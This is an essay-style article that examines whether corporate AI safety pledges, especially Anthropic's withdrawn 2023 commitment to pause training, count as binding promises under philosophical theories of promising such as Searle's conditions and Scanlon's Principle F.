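# Philosophical theories of promising and corporate AI safety pledges

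## AI safety pledges and the basic ideas of promising

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI company that it will, or will not, do something for the sake of safety. Companies have made many such pledges since 2023, usually while keeping the right to change them. Philosophers have argued for centuries over why promises are binding, and a pledge by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, raises that question. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. The commitment was in a document that Anthropic could amend, and the company removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Whether Anthropic broke a promise by doing so, and to whom, depends on what kind of commitment it had made and what makes a promise binding.

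### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, it was the first policy of this kind that any company had published.

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and worked by if-then rules. If a model reached a capability level that Anthropic had specified, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, it needed a corresponding set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The pause commitment followed from these rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful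 models" if scaling outruns the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. How much this would require in practice was partly open from the start. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the rewrite that it had defined the early levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

Anthropic relaxed its evaluation procedures in Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024. It replaced its fixed list of tests with a general duty to argue that a model was still far enough from the danger thresholds, and it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also acknowledged some small lapses under the old rules, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, dropped a lesser commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time Anthropic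 built models at the level below. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed one security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The central pledge remained throughout these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

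Version 3.0 ended that on 24 February 2026, after about 29 months. Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with plans, reports and a narrower set of conditional commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A published Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets for security, alignment and other work, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and commits to grading itself on. One goal was to build an in-house method for finding ways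 around its safeguards that would match everything outside bug-hunters had found. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as complete in October 2026, about three months early. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. GovAI valued the roadmap and the reports for their transparency but pointed out that both still rest largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

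An appendix keeps part of the old pledge. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one past the point where AI dramatically speeds up AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In both situations, Anthropic gives up comparatively little by stopping, because no careless rival is ready to take the lead. The appendix does not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, where the 2023 wording would still have required a pause.

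Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. In the first, version 3.1, it made explicit that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases outside the appendix. No later version had appeared by mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than the August Risk Report.

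The new arrangements saw some use in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of the August report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had now met that threshold, based on what it expected of future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still held that stopping or pausing AI development in general was "infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks,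 from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic paused nine months after it withdrew its commitment to do so. Amodei calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral", and if that is right, nobody outside Anthropic has a claim to them and the company may end them when it sees fit. Under version 2.2, an outsider could at least have argued that Anthropic owed the pause to someone. Theories of promising are about the difference between choosing to pause and owing someone a pause, even when the conduct looks the same.

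### Other pledges

Anthropic's case is the most discussed, but pledges come in several forms. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. These pledges were clearly addressed to the US government, since it had asked for them.

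In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This last commitment is close to the pause commitment, except that the signatories made it jointly and to governments.

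OpenAI first published its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic describes both as broadly similar to the RSP and counts them among the RSP's successes. Like the RSP, each is a document that a company writes for itself and puts on its website, with no named recipient.

AI companies are still making new pledges. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing in "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with employee-like access. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a later set of voluntary commitments, advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

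### What a promise involves

In a simple case, Ana promises Ben on Monday that she will drive him to the airport at six on Friday morning, and Ben thanks her. Ana, who makes the promise, is the *promisor*, and Ben, who receives it, is the *promisee*.

Ana now has a *directed obligation*: she owes the lift to Ben in particular. If she stays in bed, she wrongs Ben, and he can complain on his own behalf in a way that others can't. Carl, who overheard the conversation, may think less of Ana, but she has not wronged him. Many duties are not owed to anyone in particular. Ana ought to drive carefully whether or not she has promised to, and likewise an AI company ought not to release a model if it has good reason to think the model will help people make weapons. The company has that duty even without a pledge, but a pledge may add a duty to someone in particular, who then has a complaint of their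 own if the company breaks it.

A promise usually needs something from the promisee too. If Ana leaves Ben a voicemail offering to come and he never plays it, most people would hesitate to say that she has promised him anything yet. Philosophers call the missing element *uptake* and disagree about how much of it a promise requires. Ben may only have to hear the offer, or he may have to accept it or even believe that Ana will come. This is a serious difficulty for treating a safety policy on a website as a promise, because most of the people it concerns will never read it.

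*Release* is the promisee's act of freeing the promisor. If Ben rings on Wednesday to say that his sister will take him, Ana no longer owes him the lift. She can't free herself by ringing Ben to say that she has changed her mind. That call gives him notice, but he can still insist on the lift, unless Ana reserved a way out when she made the promise. Companies try to reserve one with revision clauses, which let them change or drop their pledges. Release also differs from having a good excuse. If Ana's daughter falls ill in the night, Ana may rightly stay at home, but she should still ring Ben, explain, and perhaps help him find a taxi. This remaining obligation is called a *residual duty*.

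### Four accounts of why promises bind

None of this explains why Ana's words have this effect. On the *expectation account*, a promise binds because the promisor knowingly leads the promisee to expect that she will perform. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, Ana must drive because Ben wanted to be sure of his lift and she deliberately gave him that assurance. On the *reliance account*, a promise binds because it invites the promisee to plan around it and so exposes him to loss. Ana must drive because Ben, counting on her, has made no other arrangements and may miss his flight. On the *practice account*, promising is a valuable social practice with rules, and anyone who makes a promise takes part in it. If Ana used the practice to gain Ben's trust and then ignored its rules, she would take unfair advantage of everyone who follows them. On the *authority account*, Ana has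 given Ben the right to decide whether she must drive him on Friday. She may not stay in bed without his permission, much as she may not take back a book that she has given him.

Ordinarily, all four theories imply that Ana should set her alarm. Their conclusions differ when one of the usual features of a promise is missing.

Suppose Ben knows that Ana often oversleeps. He accepts her offer out of politeness, but he doesn't expect her to keep her word, so he books a taxi. On Friday she oversleeps. On the expectation account, it is hard to explain how she has wronged him, because she never led him to expect anything. The reliance account has the same difficulty, because Ben risked nothing on her word. On the practice account, she is still bound because she made a promise. She is also bound on the authority account, because Ben can hold a right without expecting Ana to respect it.

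Now suppose Ben trusts Ana completely, but she cancels on Thursday evening just because she wants to sleep in. Taxis are plentiful and a friend who owes Ben a favour will pay for one, so he loses nothing. If the duty exists to protect people from loss, Ana has done nearly all it requires by warning him. Scanlon would disagree, because Ben wanted assurance of a lift but got only assurance of a lift or a phone call. On the authority account, the timing of the call doesn't matter, because Ana made a decision that was Ben's to make. On the practice account, the answer depends on the rules, and in promising as most people know it, notice alone doesn't cancel a promise.

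In the last variation, Ana makes no promise. She has often mentioned that she drives past the airport on Fridays and would have room for a passenger. She notices that Ben has begun to count on this and has stopped looking for a taxi, but she says nothing, and on the day he needs the ride she takes another road. On the practice and authority accounts she has broken no promise, because she neither invoked the practice of promising nor gave Ben a right, though she may have been unkind. On the reliance account she owed him at least a warning. The broad form of the expectation account supports the same conclusion. Scanlon's own principle is narrower, since it applies to someone who sets out to assure another person, and Ana merely let Ben's belief grow.

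These variations have counterparts among safety pledges. Many observers never believed that an AI company would stop work for safety, and if uptake requires belief, it is unclear what such a company could owe them. Anthropic's withdrawal resembles the Thursday phone call in that the company publicly gave its reasons and said it was changing the policy before it reached the higher safety levels. People can also come to count on more than a text contains. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic insider wrote about the change in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always been able to revise the RSP, but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast.

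### Why the question is moral as well as legal

A pledge may be morally binding even if courts would not enforce it. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, courts generally enforce a promise only if the promisee gave something in exchange for it and the parties meant to create legal relations. Anthropic's pause commitment probably fails both tests, because the public paid nothing for it and Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". Ben could not sue Ana over the lift either, but most people would still think she owed him something.

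The law applies to some pledges. Courts sometimes protect a person who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result, and investors may have a claim if a company misleads them about its policies. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. But Anthropic meets those requirements through separate documents, and a legal duty to have a framework is different from a duty to keep a particular commitment in it.

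A company's legal freedom to withdraw a pledge therefore does not settle whether withdrawing it is wrong. The question matters here because Anthropic published the RSP partly to influence others. It says it hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that lawmakers would draw on them, and it reports that both happened to some extent. A pledge can influence others in this way only if they take it seriously. A company that sought this response needs a better answer to those who object to its withdrawal than that they had no contract.

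## Whether a company's safety policy counts as a promise

Companies write many of their safety pledges in the form "we will", which can express a prediction, an intention, an internal policy or a promise. For example, Anthropic writes in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if a model needs stronger safeguards before they are ready, "we will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Someone outside the company can complain that Anthropic owed them this action only if the sentence is a promise.

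### Predictions, intentions, policies and promises

The British philosopher J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, found the same ambiguity in "I shall be there". If someone asks whether that is a promise, the speaker may say yes, or he may say that he only intends to come, or that he knows his own weaknesses and foresees that he will probably turn up.

A promise differs from a prediction, a stated intention or an internal policy because it gives someone else a say in whether the company may change its mind. A company that predicts it will pause, and then doesn't, has misjudged itself. If it states an intention to pause and later changes its mind, it hasn't made a mistake, as long as it meant what it said at the time. An internal policy is firmer, because staff must follow it until someone with the authority to amend it does so, which can take a while. Holden Karnofsky, who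 led the 2026 revision of the RSP, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect. But a policy can be hard to change without anyone outside the company having a right to it. A restaurant may close every Monday for thirty years, and still no customer can insist that it stay closed.

Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018), in *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, similarly distinguish a corporate commitment from an aspiration, an aim or a prediction. On their account, only the commitment creates an obligation that overrides later reasons such as profit. The company owes this obligation to another party, who may demand compensation or at least an apology if the company fails to meet it. One of their examples is a 2017 pledge by Amazon, Nike and others to help cut American carbon emissions by 26 per cent by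 2025. That pledge had no obvious single recipient, so they evidently don't think a commitment needs one.

A company's choice of verb is only weak evidence of whether it is making a promise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic "commits" to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and to giving staff a way to report breaches anonymously, but these read more like internal policy than like promises to the public.

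### Searle's conditions

Promising is a *speech act*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines, as a first approximation, as an act that one can perform by saying that one is doing so. Someone can promise by saying "I promise", but can't convince an audience just by saying "I convince you". Austin insisted that saying "I promise" does more than report a private decision. He mentions Hippolytus, the character in Greek tragedy who protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and answers that our word is our bond. A person who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping the promise has still made one, though in bad faith.

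In *What is a Speech Act?* (1965), the philosopher John Searle turned this idea into nine conditions for a sincere promise. A sentence in bold on the second page of Anthropic's first RSP is a good test case for them. In it, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of new models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

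Many of Searle's conditions are easy for a safety policy to meet. The speaker and the hearer must understand each other, and the speaker must be serious and not under threat. The sentence must express a definite future act of the speaker's own, which can include holding back from something. Anthropic can promise to pause its own work, but it can't promise that the whole industry will pause, because nobody can promise what someone else will do. The industry-wide recommendations in the 2026 version therefore could not have been promises by Anthropic, however firmly it had worded them. The act also must not be something that both sides already take for granted. Searle's example is a happily married man who worries his wife by promising not to desert her in the next week. A pause meets this condition because few people take it for granted that a company will stop work on its main product.

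Searle also requires that the hearer would prefer the act to be done and that the speaker believes this. Otherwise the words are closer to a threat. People who feared a catastrophe presumably welcomed the pause commitment, while a customer waiting for the next model might have taken it as a warning. Searle assumes that the speaker is addressing a hearer who is present, but a document on a website has no such hearer. Someone must therefore identify the promisee before anyone can tell whether the commitment meets this condition.

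The sincerity condition for a promise is that the speaker intends to do what he says he will do. Searle relaxes it so that an insincere promise still counts, as long as the speaker takes responsibility for having that intention. So even if Anthropic showed that its leaders privately doubted in 2023 that they would ever pause, this would not mean the company hadn't promised to.

Searle's essential condition is harder to meet. The speaker must intend his words to place him under an obligation, and must intend the hearer to recognise this from what the words conventionally mean. If he can show that he had no such intention, he can prove that he made no promise. Searle's example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, whose landlady wrongly believed he had offered to marry her.

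Anthropic would probably struggle to claim Pickwick's excuse. The RSP's full sentence is slightly hedged, since it says that the company's commitment to the ASL scheme "implies" the pause, but Anthropic employees did not treat it as a hedge. When a critic complained that the RSP left it unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, quoted the sentence and told him that he evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. He says nearly all of them added that he should hold Anthropic to it.

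On the other side, Karnofsky writes that he always saw the original RSP as a first version to improve on. He helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of their core goals. That is good evidence of what he hoped RSPs would do, but he did not work at Anthropic when it adopted one. The company chose the word "commit", and its employees used the sentence to answer critics. It is hard to see how it could do both and still claim that it never meant to take on an obligation, although it may have meant a weaker one than its readers supposed.

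Meeting these conditions shows that someone has promised, but doesn't explain why promises should be kept. Searle compares asking how a promise creates an obligation to asking how a touchdown creates six points. He thinks one can answer either question only by stating the rule. The four accounts of promising are attempts to give a fuller answer.

### Whether a company can promise

The essential condition also assumes one speaker with one intention, but Karnofsky's post suggests otherwise. He notes that people explain the 2026 change differently, and thinks this is because they understood the goals of RSPs differently from the beginning. If the people behind the document meant different things by it, it is not obvious what the company meant.

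The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation can have beliefs and intentions of its own, which are not just those of most of its members. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's rule is to pause if a model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, and three directors have to apply it:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
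|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority views contradict the rule. A company that has to act on its rule therefore can't adopt the majority view on every question. It needs a procedure, such as voting on the danger and the safeguards and then applying the rule to the results. With that procedure, it would pause even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision to pause is the company's, and a survey of the directors' opinions on pausing would not have predicted it.

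List and Pettit hold that a group organised in this way can be responsible for its actions if it faces morally significant choices, can judge the reasons for and against each option, and can control which one it takes. A company with a board, a safety officer and a written procedure for approving models seems to meet that standard. If so, differences in how people at Anthropic privately understand the policy matter less than they first appear to. The company's intention is the one it reached through its procedure, and the best evidence for that intention is the text the company adopted, together with what its representatives told people the text meant.

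Sceptics reply that this is a convenient way of talking about people. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that an agent is responsible for an act only if the same agent forms the intention and carries it out with its own body. A company has no body, and its employees carry out everything it does. Other critics point out that a company can't feel guilt, so it can't take a wronged promisee's reproach to heart. Austin remarks in passing that only persons can perform actions, though he also counts "we promise" as an obvious case of promising. A sceptic could accept that example by reading "we" as several people promising together.

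List and Pettit make the stronger case about promises. Keeping a promise requires the ability to take on an obligation, remember it and give it weight in later decisions, as companies routinely do with their debts. Guilt may help people keep their word, but a company can create other motives, for example by appointing an officer whose job is to object to breaches.

Even if companies can promise, the reason for letting them may differ from the reason for letting individuals do so. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz regarded promising as a *normative power*, an ability to create duties by acting with the intention of creating them. He thought people have this power because it is valuable to them, since it gives them more control over their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a passage in which he adds that the power's value needs a somewhat different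 explanation when institutions hold it.

Raz leaves that explanation open there. A company has no life of its own to shape, so the value of its power to promise presumably lies in what its promises do for people, such as letting governments, rivals and the public cooperate with it. People plausibly benefit from companies' general ability to bind themselves, so that a particular promise can bind even after it has turned out badly. This matters for the pause commitment, because Anthropic argued in 2026 that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. If each promise had to benefit people in order to bind, that argument might show that the commitment never bound Anthropic in the situation the commitment described, and not just that the company had an excuse. But a power to promise that failed whenever the promisor judged performance harmful would be of little use for cooperation, which was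 the reason for granting it.

### New leaders and old pledges

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He made no promise in 2023, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. If the company itself made the promise, his absence at the start makes no difference. A new finance director can't refuse to repay a loan on the grounds that she didn't sign for it, because the company borrowed the money and she acts for the company. On List and Pettit's view, this is because the procedures by which a company takes on and tracks its obligations continue while people come and go.

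Turnover weakens statements that fall short of a promise. A prediction about what a company will do is less reliable once the people it was about have left, and a statement of intention may no longer hold under new leaders. This gives outsiders a reason to want a promise, particularly about events that may be years away.

On the sceptics' view, if there was a promise, it was made by the people who ran Anthropic in 2023. They could not promise the company's future conduct as if it were their own, but Searle allows that a person can promise to see that someone else does something. Anyone who left would then have little power to keep the promise, and anyone who stayed would have owed it some defence. After the revision, the philosopher Robert Long similarly argued that if Hubinger called the RSP a commitment, he should have fought the change or should now say openly that Anthropic decided to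 break its commitment. Dario Amodei led the company both in 2023 and at the time of the revision, so even a sceptic can't attribute the withdrawal entirely to newcomers.

### The dispute over the word "commitment"

Much of the argument after February 2026 was about what "commitment" had meant. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, wrote that no version of the RSP was particularly clear about this. He said Anthropic had not explained how to read a commitment in a document it expected to amend, or what was at stake if it violated one, and that no secret internal version settled these questions. But he conceded that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

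Hubinger defended his earlier comment on narrower grounds. The critic had said that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger argued that the text was clear about that. Whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. Habryka replied by imagining that a user of his website asks how likely the site is to pass private messages to third parties, and he answers that the privacy policy commits him never to do so. A week later he amends the policy and sends the messages out. Habryka thinks he could not defend himself by saying that he had only described what the policy said at the time.

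The comparison is a good one, because the user asked about the site's conduct and would naturally take the answer as an assurance. Hubinger's reading is possible if one looks only at the words of the exchange, but it is less convincing given that the critic asked when the company would *actually* pause.

Habryka and Thomas also disagreed about the new version. When Thomas described Anthropic as committed to a practice under it, Habryka objected that the company had just gone to great lengths to disown the usual consequences of a commitment. He said that if he accused anyone there of breaking one, they would refer him to Karnofsky's post. He thought the company should instead say it is "intending" to do these things. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise.

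Anthropic still uses the word "commitment", and the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Yet in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the corresponding part of version 3.0 as an attempt "to signal intentions", which gives some support to Habryka's choice of verb. Changing the verb would not remove every obligation, since Austin thought that declaring an intention also commits a person to something, though to less than a promise does. But readers would at least know how much to expect. Kirby and colleagues point out that a company can disclaim an implicit commitment before it takes effect. Karnofsky's disclaimer came with the 2026 text, so it can weaken the pledges in that text but cannot change what Anthropic committed to in 2023.

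### Aspirational talk

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, defends companies whose statements about social responsibility go beyond what they do, a gap that most writers treat as hypocrisy to eliminate. Following Austin, they argue that talk is itself a kind of action, and that a company that publicly describes a better version of itself may start to become more like it. Employees and outsiders can quote the description back to management, which they could not do if the company announced only what it had already achieved.

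Karnofsky hoped that policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would push companies to act because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing, even if the standard is not ironclad. The RSP provides some evidence that this works. Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against users who try to get around a model's safeguards, largely because of pressure from the RSP. He believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

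The same pressure failed when the target was too distant. People generally understood the next safety levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years. The urgency disappeared, and the options seemed to be long shots or gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He now thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

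Critics worry that companies can come to believe their own aspirational talk. Peter Winkler, Michael Etter and Itziar Castelló (2020) argue that such talk can start a vicious circle in which a company mainly persuades itself, and that it is more likely to lead to improvement when outsiders openly contest it. Habryka's account of the security target fits this worry. He says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the target was unattainable, and that nearly all of them dismissed him, some saying he lacked the credentials to judge.

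There is also a moral objection to treating the pause commitment as only an aspiration. It applies less to the goals that have replaced the commitment, because Anthropic tells readers that they are goals, whereas in 2023 it wrote "we commit". Karnofsky reports that people inside the company have debated whether the current roadmap will motivate staff as strongly, now that Anthropic no longer says it would delay a model to meet its safety targets. He is fairly optimistic but calls it an open question. If the roadmap does motivate staff less, part of the old wording's effect came from people taking it as a promise, and Anthropic could not fairly accept that benefit and later say that it had only been describing an aspiration.

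## The expectation account: pledges as assurance

People inside Anthropic disagree about whether its new goals will motivate staff as strongly as the old commitment did, which suggests that the commitment motivated them partly because people believed it. On the expectation account, that belief also creates the duty to keep a promise. T. M. Scanlon gave the account its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he derives this duty from a wider principle about giving people assurance.

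### Principle F

Scanlon calls it Principle F. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes the full wording, which has six conditions. In plainer words, they are:

1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, unless B agrees to let A off.
2. A knows that B wants assurance of this.
3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think it has worked.
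4. B knows that A has these beliefs and aims.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this further knowledge and intention.

When all six hold, A must do the thing unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification.

The last three conditions make the assurance open between the two parties. Suppose a company wanted to calm a nervous critic and arranged for a comforting internal memo to reach him, as if by accident. He might well expect a pause, but he wouldn't know that the company was trying to assure him, so Principle F would not apply.

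The principle does not use the word "promise", because Scanlon regards promising as one of several ways to meet its conditions. In a passage quoted in van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, Scanlon suggests that promising to come at ten o'clock has the same effect as saying that one will come at ten and adding "Trust me". The speaker thereby shows he understands that it would be wrong not to turn up once he has convinced the listener.

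The conditions do not require B to lose anything. Scanlon illustrates this with a case he calls the guilty secret, in which one person knows something shameful about another and assures him that he won't reveal it. The second person has no plans that depend on whether the secret is kept, but he wants to be sure that it will be. If the first person then tells someone, he wrongs the second, even if the listener forgets the story by the next morning.

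On this view, a person can have a complaint about the pause commitment without having acted on it. Someone who feared that AI companies would race into a catastrophe, and who worried less after reading the policy in 2023, got what Scanlon thinks people want from a promise. That person can have a grievance about the withdrawal even if no catastrophe follows. Early notice may be enough to satisfy Scanlon's other principles, about manipulation, due care and preventing loss, but it doesn't satisfy Principle F, which requires the promiser to keep the promise.

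### The six conditions and the pause commitment

The first condition depends on who expected what. Oliver Habryka's comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* give the most detailed evidence, though from one side. He says that when he warned people that China would steal the models of leading AI companies, they often answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Employees told him that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed hackers. He says that none of them told him the policy held only if other companies adopted similar ones, and that at most they said Anthropic would revise it as it learned what worked.

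Karnofsky points out in the same discussion that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. A careful reader therefore had reason to expect a pause only in more favourable conditions, and Principle F would protect only that expectation. He is also surprised that people who complain of a broken promise so rarely say who promised what, although he guesses that the complaint has some truth in it.

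He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. But a company can be responsible for an impression it gave through carelessness, and Principle F applies only if the company set out to create the expectation.

It is easier to show that people wanted assurance and that Anthropic knew this, because people kept asking its employees for it. As Karnofsky describes them, they doubt that AI companies will behave well under pressure, so they want the companies to rule out as many bad choices as possible in advance.

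It is less clear whether Anthropic aimed to give this assurance. Karnofsky's goals for RSPs did not depend on reassuring anyone. But in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, its notice of the October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it was adopting a more flexible approach "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Reassurance seems the only plausible reason to tell readers that the commitment had not changed.

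The best evidence of aim is an exchange that took place soon after the first RSP appeared. Hubinger had written an essay urging people who wanted a pause in AI development to support policies of this kind. Akash Wasil feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression of them, and complained that Anthropic's policy left pausing unclear. Hubinger told him that he evidently hadn't read the policy, and listed several conditions, including security against theft and tests by outside experts. Habryka then objected that the security measures were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pausing. But he maintained that Anthropic had already committed to a pause in some circumstances, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would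 lead to one. He suggested a prediction market on the question, and Habryka set one up.

Hubinger argued in 2026 that he was only describing the text. If so, he was trying to make Wasil expect something about a document, not about the company. This narrow reading is hard to accept because he also suggested a market on whether Anthropic would pause. Habryka notes that the market had no exception for a change of policy.

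In one of Lewinsohn's examples, a woman wants a tennis lesson from a coach who doesn't trust her to pay, so she signs an enforceable contract. To conclude that she will pay, the coach has to assume that the law won't change in the meantime. She still wants him to believe that he will be paid, and not just something about the current law, because otherwise he wouldn't come. Similarly, someone who quotes a policy to a worried critic usually wants the critic to believe something about what the company will do. The coach is safer than the critic, though, because his pupil can't rewrite contract law, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy.

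In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka drafts the reply he thinks Hubinger should have given if the narrow reading was right. Hubinger would have said that the RSP did not commit Anthropic to anything, and that it was an internal document the company had released for transparency and could change. Nobody hearing that answer would have expected a pause, and Hubinger would have conceded Wasil's point by giving it. Hubinger was only one researcher, and his aim counts as the company's only to the extent that Anthropic let its staff explain the policy to outsiders. Habryka says they did so routinely.

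In a conversation like this one, the conditions about mutual knowledge are almost certainly met. A person who asks about pausing and gets an answer knows what the answer is for, and both sides know that he knows. The conditions are harder to meet on a website. People who regularly read AI policies could recognise a commitment in bold type as an attempt to assure them, and Anthropic could foresee that they would. But most of the people whom a catastrophe would affect had never heard of the RSP and formed no expectation about it. Under Principle F, therefore, only people who followed the policy, wanted assurance and believed what they read or heard have a claim, and they are a fairly small group. If Anthropic owed a pause to anyone else, it was for some other reason.

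### Giving reasons instead of one's word

Even for this group, it is doubtful that assurance alone creates the duty. Lewinsohn imagines Jacob, who is in his last year of high school while his country is at war. His father is losing sleep for fear that he will enlist. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he gives his reasons for not enlisting: he condemns the way his country is fighting, he has shin splints, and he plans to go to university with his girlfriend and work for pacifism. His father stops worrying. Then the relationship ends, Jacob decides that the enemy is worse, he hears of boots that would protect his legs, and a close friend dies in the fighting. He prepares to enlist, relieved that he never promised his father he wouldn't.

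Jacob may have reason to spare his father pain, but Lewinsohn thinks Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, whereas he would if he had promised. Yet Jacob seems to have met all six conditions of Principle F. He set out to make his father expect that he would not enlist, he knew his father wanted to be sure of it, and all this was in the open. If so, the principle is too broad and fails to explain what a promise would have added.

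A defender of the principle could answer that Jacob only led his father to expect that he wouldn't enlist *unless his reasons changed*. Lewinsohn replies that Jacob was openly trying to stop his father worrying, which required his father to believe that he would not enlist at all. The defender's reasoning would also imply that promises create no duty. A promise convinces people only if they assume that the promisor keeps his promises, so by the same reasoning he would only have a duty to perform unless he breaks his promise, which he could satisfy by breaking it.

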